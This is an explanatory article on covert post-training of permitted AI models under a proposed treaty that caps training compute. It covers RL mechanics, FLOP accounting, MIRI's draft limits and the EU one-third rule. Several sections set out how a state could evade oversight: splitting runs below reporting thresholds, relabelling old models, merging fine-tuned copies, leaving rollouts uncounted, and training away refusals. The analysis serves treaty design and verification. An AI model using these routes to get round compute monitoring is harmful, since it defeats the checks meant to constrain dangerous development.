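# Covert post-training of permitted AI models under a treaty that limits training compute

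## Pre-training, post-training and limits on training compute

Covert post-training is the secret further training of an AI model that a treaty lets a state keep and use. No such treaty exists yet. Researchers who have designed one usually propose limiting training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, because inspectors might be able to check it. Such a limit blocks new, larger models but leaves earlier ones in use, including open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A state could secretly train one of these earlier models further, using far less compute than its original training took. How much the state would gain, and whether anyone would notice, depend on how developers make models and on what the compute limit counts.

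### From raw text to a working agent

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights, which encode nearly all of its capabilities, so anyone who copies the weights file has the model. Training changes the weights, while inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, leaves them unchanged.

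A developer who wants a model that repairs software bugs begins with pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. She assembles an enormous body of text from web pages, manuals and public code, and the model practises predicting it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. After the words "the function returns the sum of the two", the model might give "numbers" a probability of 40%. If the next word is "numbers", the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and several programming languages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

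What comes out is a base model, the model from which further training starts. Hers is not yet much use. Given one bug report, it may simply carry on with another, because on the web one bug report often follows another. (A state evading a treaty need not go back this far. Its base model could be a finished chatbot, since nothing about a finished chatbot prevents more training.)

All training after this point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the developer might collect a few thousand bug reports, each with an engineer's fix, and train the model to predict the fix from the report. This works the same way as pre-training but uses a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Afterwards, the model tends to answer a bug report with a fix.

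Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory and arithmetic. A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns), where r is small. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. LoRA mostly saves memory, because training has to keep extra records for every weight it changes. It saves less arithmetic, because each example still has to pass through the whole model.

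Supervised fine-tuning depends on good examples that someone has already written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task itself, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights to favour what scored well. The grader can be another model trained to predict people's preferences, or an ordinary program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) treats these as separate branches of post-training. Programs are well suited to grading bug repairs, because software often comes with tests that a repair either passes or fails.

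To make an agent, the developer gives the model software that lets it open files, run tests, read error messages and try again. RL can be done with this software in place, so that a single attempt involves dozens of actions. By the end, a model that began by predicting the next word can take a bug report and work until the tests pass. Every stage changes the model's weights, but unless the developer adds some, it has the same number of weights as before and runs on the same machines.

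### One step of reinforcement learning

The report *Magistral* (2025) describes how the French company Mistral used RL to train its first reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). The RL loop has three groups of processes. Generators run the current model, verifiers score its outputs, and trainers hold the main copy of the weights and update it.

A step starts when the generators produce several attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. Suppose there are eight rollouts for one bug. A verifier scores each one. In Mistral's scheme, an answer in the required format receives 0.1, and a correct one receives a further 0.9. Code counts as correct if it passes 20 tests drawn at random from those available. (The scheme also makes small adjustments for length and language.) If all eight rollouts have the right format and three pass the tests, three receive 1.0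 and five receive 0.1, for a mean of about 0.44.

The trainers then compare each rollout with its own group. With r_i for the reward of rollout i and μ for the group's mean, the rollout's advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

which comes to about +0.56 for each success and −0.34 for each failure. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less so. Mistral also rescales the advantages across a batch of problems and restricts how strongly one update can push any token's probability. When all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Mistral discards such groups. The same consideration governs the choice of problems. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems, kept 501,000 whose answers a program could check, and after removing those that were too easy, too hard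 or probably mislabelled had 38,000 left.

Finally, the trainers send the new weights to the generators, which takes less than five seconds in Mistral's system. The generators switch to the new weights partway through an answer and continue it, because some answers take up to five times as long as others and waiting for the slowest to finish would leave chips idle.

Most of the machines in such a loop may be doing inference. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group of training machines and a larger group that only generates rollouts, while scoring runs on a separate cluster. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), generation takes up so much of the computing in recent systems because a reasoning model can generate 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for one answer. A commercial chatbot service also consists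 of machines generating text, but it has no trainer that keeps sending them updated weights.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard estimate for a training run is

$$C = 6ND$$

where N is the number of active parameters (parameters being another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To process a token, the model multiplies by each active weight once and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per weight. Working backwards to find how each weight should change costs about twice that, or 4 more.

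"Active" matters because many large models use only part of themselves at a time. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a Chinese model, gives it 1 trillion weights in all, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Hence

$$C = 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The estimate is rough because it omits some of the compute used to process long texts, as well as any failed runs and preliminary experiments. But it agrees with official practice. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which compute is typically proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's own worked example, as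 reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

An inspector who knows the hardware but not the model can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation (the share of that peak the workload achieves). The European Commission (2025) lists both methods in an annex to its guidelines. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training. At 50% utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take a thousand H100s about ten weeks.

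The figure for Kimi K2 covers only pre-training. The model then went through several stages of post-training, including RL. Moonshot AI also offers the version from before those stages for download (*Kimi K2 Base*), so anyone can do their own post-training on it. The same arithmetic works for RL. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes about 6N more. A hypothetical run of a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, on a model of this size, would take around 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the pre-training total. Real runs vary widely in size.

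### Why treaty proposals count compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, since she has to choose N and D to book the chips, but she can test capability only once the model exists. European law already relies on such estimates. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets, or is expected to meet, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. To define which models count as general-purpose, the Commission chose a single number that developers can estimate, rather than a list of tasks or capabilities, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

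Training compute also indicates how capable a model is, though imperfectly. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and detailed design for checking limits on training, calls total training compute a proven indicator of what models can do. Shavit adds that the known relationships between compute and capability do not reliably predict performance on particular tasks. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) makes a weaker claim, that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk.

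That link has since weakened. Earlier capability gains came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A count of pre-training FLOP is therefore still good evidence of whether a state could have built a large new model from scratch, but poorer evidence of how capable the models it already has have become, which is the question that covert post-training raises.

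The remaining argument is that chips are easier for inspectors to track than the other inputs to training. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few factories can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide, as of 2023, able to produce chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers tracking other inputs instead, but argues that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide. Chips are bulky and expensive by comparison, and most have no reason to be outside a data centre.

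### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Verifying a compute limit means finding the chips and checking what they do. Shavit's paper proposes a directory that would track each chip from the factory to its owner, with the last known holder responsible if it goes missing. It also proposes that chips keep records of their activity, so that inspectors can compare a random sample of those records with the training the owner declared.

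Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. This is encouraging, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But the estimate assumes that chips keep secure records and that inspectors can reliably expose false accounts of a training run, and Shavit describes the second as an unsolved problem. He also notes that owners already hold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to modify or even locate them.

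The later reports cover both tasks in more detail. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. The owner of a known site would then have to account for enough of its chip-hours that the remainder would be too few for a violation. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart survey still need years of research.

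Baker and colleagues divide verification into more specific checks. Inspectors must establish that an owner's declarations are accurate and that the declared activity is within the rules. They must also rule out undeclared work on both known and hidden chips. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the whole arrangement is roughly as good as that check. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which could in principle cover all of these checks.

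All three works focus on large operations. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end chips used for several months. Shavit excludes the fine-tuning of existing large models, although he acknowledges it can cause substantial harm. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but concede that future agreements may have to address post-training or inference.

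## What counts as a covert post-training violation

Verification schemes built for large operations have little need to say when further training of an existing model breaks a treaty. Anyone who asks whether inspectors would notice covert post-training does need to say so. A workable definition has four conditions:

- the state starts from a model that the treaty permits;
- it trains that model further in a way that breaks one of the treaty's rules;
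- it does not declare the training, or declares it falsely;
- the training gives the model a capability that the treaty aims to prevent.

What breaks a rule depends on the rule, so it helps to have an actual draft at hand before testing these conditions.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China to bring about such a halt. Article IV of their draft sets limits in training compute, with a lower ceiling for post-training:

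| Compute of the run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban |

A state that plans a run in the monitored range must report it beforehand, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Another version of the text, published online as *Article IV*, is less strict. It allows the run to go ahead if the treaty's agency neither responds within 30 days nor gives notice that it needs longer, so a declared run can be lawful even though no inspector has looked at it.

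People may keep using models from before the agreement, however much compute went into them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that they may also post-train these models up to the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed as of mid-2025. Many of these will have public weights, so the draft is meant to prevent only large modifications, not use. Its notes describe this as feasible, which is a strong claim because 16 H100s, the largest cluster that anyone may keep unmonitored, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days at the speed the draft assumes.

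The cap of 10²³ FLOP is about 3% of the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2. That is still enough for nearly 40 RL runs on a model of that size, each with a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens.

The draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods, and its examples include fine-tuning and RL. LoRA also counts, since the matrices it adds are parameters. The draft treats any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, whatever the method.

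### What each condition rules out

Training a new model from scratch in a hidden data centre is secret pre-training rather than covert post-training, because it doesn't start from a permitted model. It also breaks Article IV if it uses more than 10²² FLOP. The state has to supply all the compute itself, whereas a state that starts from Kimi K2 inherits 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. Secretly pre-training a comparable model therefore takes a much larger operation, which inspectors can look for.

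Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a permitted old model on its discharge letters, using 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and tells nobody. No rule requires it to declare so small a run. A state could secretly use the same amount of compute to obtain a capability that the treaty aims to prevent, and its run would also be within the limits of Article IV. Article I of the draft might prohibit the state's run, because it forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). However, a narrow capability, such as skill at one kind of cyberattack, need not be a step towards superintelligence. A compute limit can therefore allow a run that produces a capability the treaty aims to prevent, even if inspectors find the run.

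Better prompting and better tools don't break a training rule either. A state might write more careful instructions for an old model, connect it to a search engine, or let it make many attempts and keep the best one. Each of these can improve performance without changing the model's weights. The draft excludes prompting from its list of methods used to create advanced models because prompting doesn't change them. An old model's unexpectedly good performance is therefore weak evidence of covert training. Inspectors would first have to check whether someone had become better at getting the model to use abilities it already had.

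If a state announces a post-training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and goes ahead despite objections, the violation is not covert. The other parties know what happened and have to decide how to respond. A false declaration does count as covert, for example if a state reports 5 × 10²² FLOP for a run that took 2 × 10²³, or describes the work as inference. Between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, concealment may be the whole offence, because the same run would have been lawful if the state had reported it and the inspectors had approved it.

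The capability condition separates covert post-training from the removal of refusals. Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, and someone who holds the weights can train this behaviour away. This changes the weights, and the model then gives answers that it used to refuse, but it could already produce them. Removing refusals may do serious harm, but it does not show that post-training has made the model more capable. To tell the two apart, testers need to use the permitted model as the baseline, with its refusals removed and with good prompts and tools. If they use the ordinary chatbot instead, they will mistake the removal of refusals for a gain in capability.

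A state could also secretly use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model for something harmless, such as translation between two minor languages. Scher and colleagues would still treat this as a grave violation. Under their Article II, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption is harsh when the training is harmless, but inspectors would need the new weights to prove what the training added, and a state that had hidden the training would be unlikely to hand them over. The capability condition is therefore more useful for deciding which violations matter most than for proving that a violation occurred.

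Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is a borderline case. If the student is a permitted base model, this is post-training and the cap applies, but the capability comes from the teacher. If the treaty also permits the teacher, the state could have run the teacher instead, and has mostly gained a cheaper copy. If the teacher is forbidden, or another state restricts access to it, the more serious breach is making the teacher or gaining access to it, and the remedy is to guard the teacher. In the central case of covert post-training, the state has no such teacher and produces the capability through its own fine-tuning or RL.

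### The European one-third rule

European law already has a compute threshold for further training, though for a milder purpose. It helps determine when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider itself under the AI Act, with duties such as documentation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

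If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk (the Act's class for the most capable models) and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Crossing the threshold is not an offence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data, although those who modify systemic-risk models take on further duties, including notification. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the same page, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

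If a treaty used this rule as its limit, the limit would be much looser than MIRI's for large models and stricter for small ones. One third of Kimi K2's pre-training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap. For a small model pre-trained with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, one third is 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the cap. The two limits are equal for a model pre-trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger, and it did not want to treat small and large models unequally. That is a reasonable aim for a law on documentation, but in a treaty a relative limit would give the largest compute allowance to the largest existing models, which are usually the most capable starting points. A fixed cap instead allows less training data for larger models. With 10²³ FLOP, a state can train a model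 with 3.8 billion active parameters on about 4.4 trillion tokens, but one with 32 billion on only about 520 billion. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, so the rule would have covered little post-training when it was written.

### Which operations count

A limit in FLOP also needs a rule about which operations to include. In pre-training the choice makes little difference, since nearly all the compute goes directly into updating the weights. In RL the model also has to generate rollouts, at about 2N FLOP per token against 6N for training. If the developer trains on a share f of the tokens the model generates, the cost per generated token is

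$$c = 2N + 6Nf.$$

The share f falls below 1 when the developer discards some rollouts, as Mistral did. It can exceed 1 if the developer trains on the same rollouts several times. The formula leaves out the compute used for grading and some of the extra work that long texts require.

With f = 1, each generated token costs 8N FLOP in all, of which 6N is training. With f = 0.25, the total is 3.5N, of which only 1.5N is training. For a model with 32 billion active parameters under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, this gives:

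| Share trained on | Does the rule count rollouts? | Counted FLOP per generated token | Generated tokens under the cap | Compute the state really uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | Yes | 8N | 0.39 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| f = 1 | No | 6N | 0.52 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| f = 0.25 | Yes | 3.5N | 0.89 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| f = 0.25 | No | 1.5N | 2.1 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP |

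If the rule doesn't count the compute used to generate rollouts, the state can use 1 + 1/(3f) times the nominal cap, where f is the fraction of rollouts it trains on. The excess is a third of the cap when the state trains on every rollout, and it grows quickly as f falls. The same run could therefore violate a treaty under one reading and be lawful under another.

MIRI's draft leaves unclear whether RL rollouts count as training compute. It defines a training run as a "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which most naturally includes rollouts because RL requires them. But neither its definitions nor Article IV explicitly includes them, and MIRI acknowledges that the methods for counting FLOP still contain ambiguities.

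The annex to the European guidelines is more specific and uses two measures. For most models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, and to decide whether a model is one, it counts cumulative compute, which covers nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Under the cumulative measure, a developer who privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the generation of all 100. If the samples are equally long and the model generates them itself, f is 0.1, and the count is 2.6N per generated token instead of 0.6N. The annex does not mention rollouts, but the same reasoning would include them. It excludes evaluations, the training of separate reward models, experiments that yield only lessons for the staff, and the compute used to train a teacher for distillation.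 Because the teacher's training is excluded, distillation can give a student some of the results of a far larger run while adding little to the student's total.

The choice of estimation method can unintentionally decide whether rollouts are counted. Multiplying chips by running time includes rollouts if the machines that generate them are included, while applying 6ND to the training tokens leaves them out. With either method, the Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate. Even with f = 1, the total including rollouts is a third higher than the training compute alone, which is just outside that margin.

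A treaty would be better if it explicitly counted the compute used for rollouts toward the training limit. Rollouts help produce the model's capability, and leaving them out gives developers an incentive to generate many and train on only a few. But counting them requires inspectors to distinguish rollouts from ordinary inference, which may run on the same kind of machine.

(Lower numerical precision, at least, offers no way around either count. The Commission counts every operation equally, and MIRI takes either the raw total or its equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher.)

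### Splitting, relabelling and merging

A cap on each run does not limit the total training a model receives, because a developer can stop, save the weights and continue a month later. The result need be no different from that of a single long run. Suppose a state trains the same old model 20 times in succession, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time. The total is 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above MIRI's cap for post-training, but each run is below the level at which Article IV requires a report. Whether the state has broken a rule depends on whether these count as 20 runs or one, and the draft gives no test for this. An inspectorate could argue that a planned series is a single process, but it would have to show that the state planned the series, which is harder than establishing how many chip-hours it used.

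European law closes part of this gap. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, and the provider must track the cumulative compute. When another company modifies the model, the Commission compares "the modification" with the original, and its guidelines have no rule for successive modifications. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and bring the total to almost twice the original without any of them crossing the one-third threshold.

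One fix would be to keep a running total of all post-training compute used on a model since the permitted base model, instead of counting each run separately. A new developer would inherit the total along with the weights. This would work tolerably for declared models but badly for open-weight models, whose users can publish modified versions without recording the compute they used. Negotiators would also have to decide whether abandoned attempts count. If a state trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the best, that version has received only one fiftieth of the compute the state used to find it. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over training settings, which suggests that all 50 should count.

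A state might continue pre-training an old model on another trillion tokens of ordinary text, using the same method as before. MIRI's definitions clearly treat this as post-training, whatever the state calls it, because the model predates the agreement. The lower cap therefore applies. The limit for a new model is ten times higher, so a state has an incentive to present an old model as a new one. It could build a larger network, copy an old model's weights into part of it and declare the result new. States could dispute whether this is still training "performed on" an old model. The European annex avoids this dispute for cumulative compute by requiring developers to count the compute behind any existing weights that they build into a model.

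Merged models are the hardest to fit into a rule about training. A developer can fine-tune several copies of one base model for different tasks and then average their weights. The merged model may keep some of each copy's skills, to varying degrees. Suppose there are five copies, each with 9 × 10²² FLOP of post-training. Every run is below MIRI's cap, but the total is 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Averaging takes almost no compute, and since a plain average does not optimise anything, it may not count as a training run under the draft. The European Commission includes the compute behind all the merged weights in the cumulative total. A sensible treaty version of that rule would count the shared base model once and each copy's post-training in full, which would put the merged model in this example at more than four times the cap.

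## What post-training adds to a base model, and at what cost

A covert run matters most when it gives the model a capability that the treaty aims to prevent. Post-training raises test scores, but researchers disagree about how RL does it. Some think RL mostly helps a model find on its first attempt answers that it could already find in many. Others think RL can also enable a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Under the first view, a state that secretly trains a permitted model gets a more reliable version of what it already had, while under the second it may also get capabilities that no prompting would have drawn out of the base model.

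### Counting the problems a model can solve in k attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test consists of two software bugs. The base model repairs bug A in 10% of attempts and bug B in 5%. After RL, it repairs bug A in 90% of attempts and never repairs bug B. The average over the two bugs is then:

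| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 32% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks six times as good as the base model. With 64 attempts, the base model repairs almost everything, while the trained model still repairs only one bug. RL has made the model reliable on bug A but unable to repair bug B.

Testers do not know p, so they draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

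$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all incorrect. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### Evidence that RL concentrates existing ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, with k up to 1,024, to compare models before and after RL. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In every case a program graded the answers during training, a setting called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

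With one attempt, the trained models did better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps on problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They then tested it on those problems, on others from the same collection, and on a separate set called MATH500:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
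|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, held out | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The single-attempt score on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell slightly. Most of the progress on held-out Omni-MATH problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the held-out ones. Much of the later learning was therefore probably specific to the training problems.

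A base model that tries hundreds of times might guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. They also compared which problems a base model and its RL-trained version solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model failed to solve only one of those.

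This is good evidence that short RL runs on models of this size mostly raise the probability of answers the base model could already give. It is weaker evidence that RL narrows what a model can do, because the differences at 256 attempts are small and vary in direction. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Yue and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also leave open whether much longer training would take a model past its base, and suggest that training with many turns of interaction might.

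*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar result. After RL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when giving its single most probable answer. The base model also solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. However, GSM8K problems are school-level, and a base model can probably solve nearly all of them with enough samples, so the test leaves little room to detect new abilities from RL.

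Researchers have also studied the models' internals, with mixed results on whether RL builds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods mostly amplify lines of reasoning that were already dominant early in training. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end, and presents them as direct evidence that RL builds new abilities. But a behaviour that the model showed very rarely would also register as close to zero, so RL may have amplified a weak ability that the model already had.

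### Evidence that RL widens what a model can solve

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer effort than the 450-step run, in which researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model through eight successive runs. Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

The puzzle result is less impressive than it looks. The starting model failed even easy algebra and arithmetic tasks because it put its answers between the wrong markers, which RL quickly corrected. Liu and colleagues also report average scores over 16 samples instead of pass@k, so their results cannot show whether the trained model solves anything that its starting model would miss in hundreds of attempts. The results do show that a small model can keep improving through a long run, provided its developers intervene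 when training becomes unstable.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tools company Cursor, describes a more direct test. Cursor used RL to train an agent for long programming tasks and tracked both its average score and its best score across K attempts, which is close to pass@k. On tasks held out of training, both scores rose together. Cursor concludes that RL was improving the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as shifting probability among solutions it already had.

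How much this proves depends on K. In the two-bug example, RL raises the score at five attempts from 32% to 50% without enabling the model to solve any bug it couldn't solve before. Both sides of the dispute would therefore expect best-of-K to rise when K is small. A rise at several hundred attempts would be much harder to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' results. The two sets of experiments also used different training. Composer's model learned from long interactions with a working codebase, which is close to what Yue and colleagues thought might overcome the limits they found.

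*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites other studies in which pass@k rose substantially after RL. Its explanation is that RL improves steps the model can already carry out, which can let it complete long solutions that the base model never produced. Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raised the success rate to 90% per step, the model would complete the task about 12% of the time. A tester who allowed 256 attempts would almost certainly record a new capability, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

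However, RL has almost nothing to reward when a model succeeds only once in a million attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) found in synthetic experiments that RL which rewards only the final outcome helped only models that already reached some complete solutions, and that mastering the separate steps was not enough. RL brought large gains after supervised training on how to combine the steps had made complete solutions reachable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a compatible view by argument: reward alone mostly reweights what the model already does, but RL can help create a capability when developers combine the reward with search, interaction or new information.

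The most plausible reading of the evidence seems to be that what RL adds depends on how close the base model already is to complete solutions and on what else the training supplies.

For a treaty, whether a model needs one attempt or 256 to succeed may matter more than whether a capability counts as new. Someone with an automatic checker can run a permitted base model 256 times and keep the answer that passes, but without a checker they have no way to choose among the answers. People also can't retry freely when an agent acts on a live system and a failed attempt has consequences. RL that only makes correct answers the base model already produces more likely can therefore turn an ability that rarely shows up into one that people can use. A fair baseline gives the base model as many attempts, and as good a checker, as a real user would have.

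### Expressing the gain as pre-training compute

A rise of 10 points on a mathematics test and a rise of 10 points on a general-knowledge test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which pre-training would have to grow to bring the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an enhancement, and an unenhanced model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score, then

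$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 on a programming test means the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model with ten times its pre-training compute.

Davidson and colleagues derived their estimates, many of them lower bounds, from published results rather than new experiments. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Since GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

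Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, before reasoning models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also cover techniques that don't count as post-training here, such as putting worked examples in the prompt, which had a gain above 26 on one benchmark.

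A large compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can overstate how much a model has improved overall. Fine-tuning InstructGPT on human examples and preferences produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests, so the result did not generally match a model trained with 3,900 times the compute. The gain was so large because predicting web text is an inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and warn that the gains from post-training are often narrower than those from more pre-training.

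*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites their survey, applies the idea to the whole field. It estimates that effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year from pre-training alone, and more than thirtyfold once post-training enhancements are included. This implies that post-training contributes a factor of about three a year, a loose average over very different techniques.

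### DeepSeek-R1

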